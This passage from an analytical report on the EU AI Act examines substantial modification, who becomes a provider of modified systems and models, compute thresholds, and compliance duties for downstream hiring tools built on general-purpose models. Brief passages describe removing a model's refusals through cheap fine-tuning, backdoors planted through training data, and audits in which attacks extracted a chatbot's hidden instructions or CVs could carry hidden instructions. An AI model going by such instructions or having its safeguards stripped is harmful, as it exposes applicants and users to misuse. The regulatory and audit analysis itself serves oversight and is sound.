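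The definition also assumes that one can judge each system separately. Schnurr describes a hospital that links systems from different vendors. The first system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another watches for deterioration after the operation, and its alarm thresholds depend on the first system's risk classes. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, under a plan it declared in advance. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But nobody has validated the alarm system on the new scores, and its warnings may get worse even though the system itself hasn't changed. It is not obvious which vendor would have to reassess what, or whether the hospital should.

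### A retailer changes its hiring tool

Schnurr's main case is close to the running example. The paper is part of a CERRE series that received support or input from several of the think tank's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the contents. Microsoft sells a general-purpose assistant, and all three companies would benefit if regulators accepted frequent updates without new assessments.

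In this case, a retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's personnel department later reconfigures the system to evaluate employees for promotion as well, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never used in training or validation. The department also adds a function that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they fit the job.

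Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover them. Both parts of the definition apply. Promotion is a different use from recruitment in Annex III, and Schnurr thinks one can assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial. The video function affects compliance because it adds types of data and error that the vendor never tested. The retailer made the changes, so it becomes the provider of the modified tool. If the video function inferred candidates' emotions from their faces or voices, the retailer would have a more serious problem, because Article 5 prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

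Schnurr then changes one element at a time, in four variants, and mostly leaves the answers to future guidance. But the text of the Act supports some provisional answers.

In the first variant, the retailer uses the tool, unchanged, for every job it advertises. This is still recruitment, so the tool stays under the same entry in Annex III. But the definition refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, which in this case was entry-level retail work. Nobody has tested whether the scores are meaningful for accountants or regional managers. The retailer has a good argument that adding warehouse jobs is not a substantial modification, but a much weaker one for senior or specialised posts.

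In the second variant, the personnel department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this, tested it and set limits on the shift, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the vendor did not plan for it, the retailer takes a risk each time it retrains, because the high-risk requirements cover both accuracy and data quality. A small shift might not affect compliance, but the retailer would need to measure it to know.

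The retailer might also adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off on a configuration screen supplied by the vendor. Schnurr notes that this can change the tool's risks even though no code or training data changes. Under the definition, the vendor must have foreseen such changes in the conformity assessment. It evidently expected customers to change the settings, since it designed the screen, but that doesn't show that the assessment covered those changes. A careful vendor would test a range of settings and block any outside it. A retailer that stays within the tested range should remain a deployer.

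In the last variant, the vendor itself replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version that significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The vendor remains the provider, but whether it must repeat the conformity assessment is an open question. A vendor can hardly assess a model that does not exist yet, but it might define in advance the tests for any replacement and the results it must achieve. Whether such a plan makes the replacement "foreseen" is one of the most important questions for products built on frontier models, because laboratories release new versions often and withdraw old ones.

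Schnurr recommends that routine changes normally stay outside the rules, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. The series' supporters would want this too. But Schnurr also suggests a safeguard that would place a burden on them, by periodically checking whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. Without this check, a vendor could change a tool completely over two years without any single step requiring a new assessment.

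### Assistants and agents

Clause (c) is easiest to apply when a company decides to use a general system for a listed purpose, as the employer does in version 2, and harder when nobody makes such a decision.

Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees. Personnel officers still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and experience. In another example, university lecturers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. Schnurr finds it unclear in both cases whether the organisation has become a provider. The assistant was never high-risk, so there is no initial conformity assessment to compare the new use with.

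A systematic comparison of candidates is an evaluation, so the personnel officers' use probably falls within Annex III. It is harder to say whether the company has *modified the intended purpose* of the assistant. On a broad reading, anyone who uses the assistant for a listed purpose modifies its intended purpose. DLA Piper comes close to this view when it argues that the user defines the purpose of a multi-purpose assistant. A single recruiter could then make an employer the provider of a high-risk system without the management's knowledge.

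On a narrow reading, a company changes the purpose only if it does something comparable to a provider specifying one, such as writing standing instructions, building a template or telling its staff to use the assistant for screening. This reading fits the Act's wording better and leaves room for its separate category of foreseeable misuse, which would have little content if every such use changed the purpose. It also avoids the result Schnurr warns about, in which a low threshold turns many ordinary deployers into providers.

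But the narrow reading gives employers a reason not to check how their staff use AI. If personnel officers use an assistant to compare candidates every day and management never records this, the system has no high-risk provider and the applicants have none of the protections in Chapter III. DLA Piper makes a related point that support tools in personnel departments may drive decisions in practice, particularly at scale or in early filtering. A workable rule might treat a practice that managers know about and tolerate as a decision to adopt it, though the Act contains no such rule.

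Clause (c) is also difficult to apply to agents. Suppose a company connects a general-purpose agent to its internal files and asks it to find savings in the customer service department. The agent reads performance records, compares the staff and recommends which temporary contracts to end. Evaluating workers to decide on dismissal is a listed use, but the agent's supplier did not intend it, and the company asked only for savings. Schnurr concludes that clause (c) is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from someone's choice to deploy them for that purpose.

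The draft classification guidelines' rule on linked systems covers agents, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox notes, but it establishes only that an arrangement is high-risk, not who its provider is. If an employer deliberately connects several suppliers' agents to select staff, the employer is the best candidate for provider. It has arguably developed a new system for its own use, which would make it the provider under Article 3. If not, it has changed the agents' purpose under clause (c).

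Neither argument works well for the agent that was only asked to find savings. Its supplier could have blocked access to personnel decisions or warned customers about them, and the company could have limited the agent's files and instructions. A rule that made the supplier responsible for every foreseeable result would resemble paragraph 12 of the draft. If the company were responsible instead, it would have to monitor what its agents do. Holding the company responsible seems closer to the structure of Article 25, which depends on who changes a system after the sale, but it would make companies providers of systems they never meant to create.

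### The planned guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In its draft on classification, the Commission wrote that it was preparing the Article 25 guidelines, which would explain the three clauses in more detail. A Commission list reprinted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes separate guidelines for each subject. No draft of either seems to be public as of early December 2026, a year before the Annex III duties begin.

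For companies that build on general-purpose models, the guidelines should settle at least these questions:

- whether staff can change a system's purpose just by using it, or whether the organisation must take a deliberate step;
- who the provider is when an agent takes up a high-risk task by itself, or when several suppliers' agents form a high-risk system together;
- when a wider use within one entry of Annex III, such as a new group of jobs, becomes substantial;
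- whether a provider can plan for the replacement of the underlying model, and how precise the plan must be;
- what happens under clause (c) if the initial provider has classified its system wrongly.

Schnurr proposes a method for separating routine updates from substantial ones. The Commission would sort changes by the layer at which they occur: the model, the surrounding system (including its tools and standing instructions), the safeguards, and the organisation of human oversight. It would also publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. EU guidance on medical devices already contains such examples, with a flowchart for software changes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification almost exactly as the AI Act does. In a draft on that law, the Commission asks whether a software update opens new ways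 to attack the product. The method could work for the AI Act too, although questions about security alone could miss an update that makes a hiring tool less fair.

### A separate test for models

None of these rules makes a company the provider of a *model*. A retailer that retrains its hiring tool may become the provider of the tool while another company remains the provider of the model inside it. A company that extensively retrains an open-weight model and publishes the new weights may become a model provider without building a system.

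The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

Version 4 of the running example shows how high this threshold is. Suppose the Chinese company's model has 70 billion parameters and its training data came to 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token:

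6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

One third of this is 2.1 × 10^24. The Dutch firm fine-tunes the model on 100,000 past job applications of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 600 million tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, or 0.004 per cent of the computation used in the original training. The firm would have to use more than 8,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

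The number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out of the comparison. Under this estimate, the test is whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For the Dutch firm, that threshold would be five trillion tokens, far more than any employer's archive of applications contains.

If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 operations for other general-purpose models. The table applies both rules to the model above and to a hypothetical systemic-risk model whose training took 5 × 10^26 operations.

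| Original model | Threshold if the original computation is known | Threshold if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^26, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The substitute threshold is about 63 times lower for the first model and 50 times lower for the second, so companies that modify a model are more likely to become providers of their versions if its developer keeps the training figures secret. The Dutch firm would still not become a provider, since even the lower threshold corresponds to about 80 billion tokens on its model.

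The AI Office earlier proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations for modifying general-purpose models without systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, someone who trained a large model on a set of documents would have become a provider, but someone who trained a small model on the same documents would not.

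A company that modifies a model enough to become its provider has limited duties. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

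The Commission also considers who made the modification. Some laboratories let customers fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the laboratory's servers. Control over the weights may be an important factor in these cases, so the laboratory could count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data.

A company can also become the provider of a model it has not modified. Suppose the US software company in version 3 obtained its model from a US laboratory and sold its ranking tool in the EU. The Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market along with the tool, and the laboratory as the model's provider. But if the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including the use of its model in systems intended for the EU, the software company becomes the provider of both the model and the tool.

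### Small changes to powerful models

Computation measures only how much training a modifier does, so a change can make a model much more dangerous and still fall far below the threshold. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes far less data than teaching it language and general knowledge. Removing those refusals can also take little data, because the model already has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each to remove its refusals would use less than a millionth of the original computation. Other changes, such as giving a model access to new tools, take no training at all.

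In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere, which develops language models and would benefit from lighter rules, makes a broader case against compute thresholds. It argues that a model's capabilities also depend on the quality of its data, its architecture and the techniques that others apply to it afterwards, so more computation does not necessarily mean more risk. The same argument suggests that a modification is not necessarily less risky because it uses less computation.

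The Commission acknowledges part of this problem. Its guidelines call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the one-third figure is only indicative. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes that computation is not the only criterion that could make a change significant. Under the guidelines' wording, someone who removed a model's safeguards could therefore become its provider, because the change in systemic risk is significant. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than one third of the original model's training computation, and most companies will plan around that threshold.

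*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training computation is a practical basis for thresholds because it tracks risk and is easy to measure. The argument relies on scaling laws, the observed relationships between the computation used in training and a model's prediction errors. Models with lower errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm through misuse or by pursuing the wrong goals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents a threshold as a way to identify models for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. On this view, a threshold does not have to measure risk exactly, because the scrutiny comes afterwards.

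These arguments are stronger for new models than for modified ones. Scaling laws relate a model's overall ability to its whole training run, so they give no reason to expect a small amount of further training to change its behaviour only slightly. A trigger is also useful only if it selects the cases that need scrutiny, and this one would miss a model whose safeguards someone had removed with little compute.

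The Commission defends the one-third threshold more on grounds of proportionality. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many businesses in the EU do not develop their own general-purpose models. A low threshold would impose a model provider's duties on thousands of companies that fine-tune a model for customer service or document search, and very few of those changes would make the model more dangerous. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but it expects the number to grow as companies use more computation to modify models.

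The Commission's guidelines also contain a better answer to the problem of removed safeguards. The Commission justifies extra duties for modifications above the threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should include them in its risk assessment. Before releasing the weights of a systemic-risk model, a laboratory would then have to assess how a small fine-tune could change it.

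This answer covers only models with systemic risk, because only their providers must assess systemic risks. The 70-billion-parameter model in version 4 is below the 10^25 threshold, so unless the Commission designates it, neither the Chinese company nor a small-scale modifier has to evaluate what the model can do once its refusals are removed. If the Dutch firm builds its hiring tool on a version that someone else has modified in this way, the firm must still make the tool itself meet the high-risk requirements.

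## Can a downstream provider meet the requirements with someone else's model?

The Dutch firm in version 1 of the running example must show that its CV-ranking tool meets every high-risk requirement, although it cannot see inside the model that reads and scores the CVs. It can do most of this work alone, because the requirements concern the finished tool and its intended purpose. It is less able to account for the original training data, rare failures and later changes to the model.

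| Duty | What the firm can do itself | What depends on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | List the risks to applicants, set pass marks in advance and test the tool against them | Known failures of the model |
| Data governance (10) | Check its test CVs and any data it trains on | Origin and content of the original training data |
| Technical documentation (11, Annex IV) | Describe the tool's design, tests and results | How the laboratory trained the model |
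| Logging (12) | Record each CV, instruction, setting, score and model version | Whether the version label changes whenever the model does |
| Instructions for use (13) | State the tool's purpose, accuracy and limits | Known weaknesses, such as poor results in some languages |
| Human oversight (14) | Design screens that help recruiters question and override scores | Very little |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (15) | Measure errors and attack the tool | Security of the model and its training data |
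| Quality management (17) | Write procedures and assign responsibility | Notice before the laboratory changes or withdraws the model |
| Conformity assessment (43) | Carry out the internal check | The missing facts listed above |
| Registration (49) | Enter the tool in the EU database | Nothing |
| Monitoring and incident reports (72, 73) | Collect results from employers, investigate and report | Help in tracing a fault to the model |

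Article 9(3) limits the firm's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. These can include risks that come from the model. If the model marks down foreign degrees, the firm can't retrain it, but it can hide the university's name, change the scoring instructions or choose another model. Article 9(5) requires any remaining risk to be acceptable.

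### Training data the firm has never seen

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The firm cannot check whether the text the laboratory used to train its model meets these requirements.

Article 10(6) may solve the problem. If a system is developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models", the quality criteria apply only to the test data. The firm in version 1 trains nothing, so it can argue that the exemption covers its tool. But a tool that runs on a trained model arguably does use such techniques, and the exemption fits rule-based software more naturally.

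The firm's reading is still more workable. Under the strict reading, hardly any company could build a high-risk tool on a model whose training data it cannot inspect, yet Article 25(4) expressly provides for third-party models in high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) also focuses its data questions on test data when a company uses a model without further training.

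In version 4, the firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on 100,000 past applications, so Article 10 clearly covers those applications. If earlier recruiters preferred men for warehouse jobs, the tool may learn to do the same, so the firm must look for such patterns and correct them.

To test for ethnic bias on real applications, the firm would need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The Omnibus moved the Act's exception for bias detection from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The firm can avoid much of this difficulty by testing with fictional CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

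### Explaining and overseeing a score

Providers may use pre-trained components from other companies, but Annex IV requires them to document how they used, integrated or modified those components. They must also describe the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise for and, "where relevant", the training data. The firm can explain its own scoring instructions, but not how the model weighs a career break against a degree.

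The tool's written explanations do not fill this gap, because the model generates them as text and they may not match what determined the score. The firm can check an explanation by removing a quality it cites from the CV and scoring the CV again. If the explanation cites an applicant's Spanish and the score stays the same without it, recruiters should not rely on the explanation.

The firm needs almost nothing from the laboratory for human oversight. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the tool's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The recruiter in the running example reads only the top of the list, so an override button does not help applicants further down. The firm could also show recruiters a random sample of low-ranked CVs, without scores, to give them a chance to notice mistakes.

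The employer, as deployer, has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them, and it must inform staff and their representatives before using such a system on employees. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers who might suffer harm and what the deployer would do about it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers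 that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council therefore needs an assessment for a hiring tool, but a private employer normally does not.

### Unstable scores and changing models

A language model can give the same CV different scores on different runs, because developers usually set it to choose somewhat randomly among likely next words. Suppose repeated scores for each CV follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100, and two applicants' average scores are 2 points apart. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so scoring each CV once will put the applicants in the wrong order about 32 per cent of the time. Averaging nine runs per CV reduces this to about 8 per cent but costs nine times as much to run. The firm can measure the spread without the laboratory's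 help and tell recruiters to treat close scores as ties.

The firm has less control over changes to the model. If the laboratory updates the model behind the interface, the firm's earlier test results may no longer apply. Punzi and colleagues suggest version control, a fallback system and monitoring for unusual outputs. Article 17 also lists "security-of-supply related measures" among the contents of a quality management system. For this firm, these measures should include a plan in case the laboratory withdraws the model.

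Model changes can also destroy evidence. In hiring, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. The firm must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to the tool, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. Until the firm has told the authorities, it may not investigate by altering the tool in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the laboratory may already have replaced the model version that produced the scores. In version 4, the firm can keep the exact weights.

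Article 72 requires the provider to write a plan for monitoring the tool after release. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

### Who checks the result

Like most providers of Annex III systems, the firm assesses its own tool. Annex VI requires it to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, examine the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. No outsider has to approve the result, so missing information about the model will not by itself keep the tool off the market. But the firm takes the risk that an authority will later ask for proof the firm does not have.

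The downstream provider must then register the tool in a public EU database, with a short description of its purpose, data and operating logic, and the instructions for use. Those instructions state the tool's tested accuracy, so a rejected applicant who knows the product's name can look up how accurate it was in testing.

In the biometric area, a provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can adopt). Otherwise, a notified body (an independent assessor designated under the Act) must examine the quality management system and the documentation. For example, the provider of a phone assistant that uses a language model and infers callers' emotions from their voices would currently need a notified body, because the technical standards are still missing.

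That body can run its own tests and, if all other means fail, obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. A provider that rents its model has no parameters to hand over. If the body finds that the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must have the system retrained before reapplying, and it may be unable to arrange this. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by delegated act, and companies that use closed models would then face the same difficulty there.

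### A checklist for hiring tools

Punzi and colleagues developed their toolkit with the development and compliance teams of a partner bank. Several of the authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They first agreed on shared terms and a scenario, then turned the law into questions, and finally looked for information that a provider would lack. In their scenario, a third-party model helps extract information from CVs, represent it numerically, score applicants and produce a shortlist, and recruiters make the final decision.

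The team broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items, all of which a provider must satisfy, and wrote 488 guiding questions to help collect evidence. Some questions are simple, such as which languages the tool supports. Others ask which candidate features the provider assumes will predict job performance, or what would happen if a third-party system failed.

A firm that uses a closed model can still produce much of the evidence. It can document its instructions to the model, compare scores across groups and test how removing parts of a CV changes the result. With an open model, it can also examine the model's internals to see which features influence the score. Some newer tools use a model to read, compare and score a CV in a single step, which Punzi and colleagues think makes conformity assessment much harder. A firm that keeps these steps separate can test each one.

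The paper finds that downstream providers may receive only a general description of the model, while more detailed information on its training and design goes to the authorities. Providers may be able to get the missing information by contract, but the laboratory that built the model usually has more bargaining power. Without that information, the provider cannot pass it on to its customers. An employer that does not understand a hiring tool's score cannot oversee the tool properly or give a rejected applicant the explanation that Article 86 may require.

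This analysis shows which facts a provider may lack, but not how often lacking them prevents compliance. The team has not yet tested the toolkit with users in real hiring settings and reports no measurements of bias. Its partner bank is also in a downstream provider's position, so the bank would benefit from more disclosure.

### Automated tests of a finished system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, approach the problem from the other end and ask how much a company can check by testing its own product. They identify seven gaps between Articles 8 to 15 and systems that generate text:

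- the same input can produce different outputs;
- the documents that a system searches for its answers change constantly, so it is hard to record which data shaped an answer;
- a new instruction or document index can change behaviour without clearly counting as a substantial modification;
- agents can act faster than people can intervene;
- the Act gives no number for adequate robustness;
- a model may have capabilities that nobody foresaw when listing its risks;
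- bias in free text can lie in tone or emphasis, which standard fairness measures do not capture.

Their software turns the requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run before release and during use. Where the Act gives no number, the company must state one and justify it. The required pass rate in robustness tests, for example, is:

required rate = max(floor, documented rate − tolerated drop)

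The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. If the Dutch firm has documented that its tool resists 96 per cent of test attacks, accepts a drop of 3 points and has a floor of 90 per cent, the required rate is 93 per cent. If it had documented only 91 per cent, the required rate would be the 90 per cent floor. A firm can therefore lower its required rate by documenting a lower one, but only down to the floor, so it matters a great deal who sets the floor.

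Paul and Nandy tried the software on two company systems and compared the results with manual audits by lawyers and engineers. One was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day, and the other generated marketing text. The software found all eight problems that the auditors had confirmed in the chatbot and all four in the text generator. Auditing the chatbot with the software took 18 hours of labour instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged.

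Several of the chatbot's problems could easily occur in a hiring tool. The company had rebuilt the chatbot's document index three times in six weeks without reassessing it, and the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. Of 200 attacks, 23 per cent extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8 per cent obtained prohibited advice. An applicant could attack a hiring tool in a similar way by hiding instructions to the model in a CV.

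To test for bias, the software sent 500 requests that differed only in what they implied about the user's background, and measured eight features of the answers. Three features varied significantly between groups, most strongly how the answers framed risk and how firm their recommendations were. The paper gives p-values below 0.001 but not the size of the differences. The Dutch firm could use the same method more easily because its tool produces a number. It could submit identical CVs under different names and compare the scores and ranks. But the chatbot's results concern advice, and neither paper measured how language models rank real or fictional applicants from different groups.

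The numbers chosen for a check also affect what counts as a failure. The chatbot's company reviewed 50 answers out of 12,000, which the software classed as far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. If 5 per cent of answers are bad, a sample of 59 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points takes a sample of about 370. Paul and Nandy do not report which target their check used.

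The trial covered only two systems, and the paper does not report how many false alarms the software raised. Both used fine-tuned models, so the results apply more directly to version 4 of the running example than to version 1. For the base model, the software checks only that the developer's training summary exists in machine-readable form, not that it is accurate or useful.

### Standards and costs

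Harmonised standards could settle many of these choices, but so far only the one on quality management, EN 18286:2026, is available. It came out in the summer, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. The Commission announced its listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as evidence of good practice, but it brings no legal presumption of compliance.

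Even EN 18286 may not give a presumption of conformity with the quality management requirements. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 40(1) gives the presumption for Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but quality management is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, so the legislators probably meant to include Section 3, but they did not change paragraph 1 to match.

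For accuracy, data quality and human oversight, the Dutch firm still has to choose its own measures and defend them. The drafting of the remaining standards is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request on 27 November for the Commission to make this process more transparent. If the standards remain unavailable, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications instead.

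Evidence on costs is limited. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure is second-hand, and costs will vary with the product. If it held for the Dutch firm and the firm had 200 customers, the cost would be about €120 to €200 per customer. The employer in version 2, which configures an assistant only for itself, would bear the whole amount if it became the provider. The Act reduces the burden on smaller companies somewhat by allowing simplified documentation and quality management in proportion to their size.

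### Can testing replace knowledge of the model?

The case for relying on tests is that the Act regulates a tool with a particular purpose. The firm could learn whether its tool ranks warehouse applicants fairly from a good test on warehouse applications, but not from even a complete account of the training data. Access to a model's weights does not make its reasoning clear either, and Punzi and colleagues acknowledge that open models are also opaque. In Paul and Nandy's trial, the chatbot's problems lay mainly in things its company controlled, such as instructions, documents, logs and reviews. However, an audit without access to the base model's training would have been unlikely to find faults in that training.

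Tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If the firm runs 3,000 representative CVs through the tool and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the tool processes a million CVs a year, that would be up to about 1,000 serious errors a year. Ordinary tests are even less likely to reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted through the training data and that appears only after a particular trigger. The firm may also overestimate the tool's accuracy if the model was trained on the test material, which the firm cannot rule out without information from the laboratory.

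The duties do not yet apply, so no provider has had to defend such a tool before an authority. On the present evidence, a careful firm can probably show that a fixed version of its tool works well enough for the jobs and applicants it has tested, but it cannot show the same for hidden behaviour or for a later version of the model. In version 1, a guarantee that the model will not change without notice would therefore help the firm more than a long description of the training data. In version 4, the firm already has a fixed copy, but no contract obliges the Chinese company to answer questions when the firm cannot explain a test result.

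## What must the upstream developer hand over?

Three provisions of the AI Act entitle a downstream provider to information from the companies whose technology it uses. Article 25(2) applies when a company takes over a system that someone else put on the market. Article 25(4) covers suppliers whose systems, models or other components become part of a high-risk system. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that want to build on it, whether or not their products are high-risk.

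| | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) | Article 53(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The initial provider of the system | The supplier and the high-risk system's provider, jointly | The provider of a general-purpose model |
| Who benefits | The new provider | The high-risk system's provider | Any company that intends to integrate the model |
| What it covers | Documentation, known failures, technical access and other help | Whatever information, access and help the parties specify in writing | At least the items in Annex XII |
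| Who is exempt | A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk conversion | Suppliers of free and open-source components, except general-purpose models | Providers of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Start date for an Annex III tool | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025 (2027 for older models) |

The Dutch firm in version 1 of the running example can rely on Articles 25(4) and 53(1)(b), but not on Article 25(2), because it built its own tool and did not replace an earlier provider. The US software company in version 3 is normally in the same position. If its laboratory has excluded the EU market, however, the company counts as the model's provider and must document a model it did not train. The employer in version 2 takes over an existing assistant, so it would naturally look to Article 25(2) for help, unless the laboratory has opted out. In version 4, the Chinese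 company's open-source licence may remove the duty under Article 53(1)(b), and nobody has signed an agreement under Article 25(4).

### The 2026 amendments

The original Article 25(2) already required the initial provider to cooperate closely with its successor but gave no examples of what to hand over. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the amending regulation, added three examples. Most of the new wording comes from an amendment in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which the Parliament adopted on 26 March, before the final negotiations.

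| | Original Act | Parliament's amendment | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate under paragraph 2 | Initial provider | Initial provider and providers of integrated general-purpose models | Initial provider |
| Examples of what to provide | None | Documentation, known limitations and failure modes, reasonable access for testing | The same, "where relevant", with "targeted" access |
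| What the opt-out mentions | Handing over documentation | Handing over documentation | Cooperating and handing over documentation |
| Suppliers named in paragraph 4 | Systems, tools, services, components, processes | No change | AI models added |

The Parliament's version would have given model developers a direct legal duty to cooperate. A laboratory would have owed the Dutch firm documentation and test access even if their contract did not mention either. Under the final text, the laboratory must instead agree with the firm in writing on what the firm needs, so the firm has to negotiate for this help.

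The addition of "AI model" to paragraph 4 probably clarifies the law more than it extends it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the CERRE paper on evolving systems, already treated models as components under the old wording. The old open-source exemption also did not apply to general-purpose models, an exclusion that would have made little sense if paragraph 4 had not covered models. But the new wording removes any argument that a laboratory's model is not a component.

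The reference to AI models and the wider wording of the opt-out in Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations, but the three examples had appeared earlier. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the political agreement, lists the changes to Article 25 among the provisions that were new at that stage. Paragraph 2 applies only when another company has become the provider through one of the three routes in Article 25(1). The briefing describes it as applying when another provider "modified or integrated" a high-risk system, but integration alone is not enough.

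The legislators gave no reason for these changes in the recitals reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, although recital 40 explains the later start date. The nearest explanations are in the original Act. Under recital 86, a replaced provider should still cooperate unless it has expressly excluded the change to a high-risk system, and under recital 88, suppliers should enable the provider of a high-risk system to comply. Neither helps a court decide how much further the legislators wanted to go in 2026.

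### What a replaced provider owes

Under the amended text, as the European Commission reproduces it, the initial provider's help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, which lists the obligations of high-risk providers;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

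These items are easiest to supply when the system was already high-risk. In the earlier example, the retailer that reconfigured its hiring tool could ask the vendor for the technical file from the original conformity assessment. That file would not cover the retailer's new video function, but it would describe how the vendor tested the ranking function and what that function's limits were.

An assistant that was never high-risk has no such file. Its laboratory may have test results for general office work but none for ranking job applicants. The text leaves unclear whether the laboratory must then write new documentation. "Making available" suggests handing over what exists, but existing documents may not be "sufficient to assess compliance". The duty covers only necessary information and reasonably expected access, so the laboratory would probably have to explain what it knows about its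 assistant but not study the employer's hiring process.

The duty to disclose known failures may be more useful than the documentation. If the laboratory discloses that its assistant gives less weight to text in the middle of long files, the employer can upload shorter files. The duty covers only known failures, so the laboratory doesn't have to search for failures that matter only in recruitment. With technical access, the employer could look for those itself, for example through a test account with a fixed version of the assistant.

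### The opt-out

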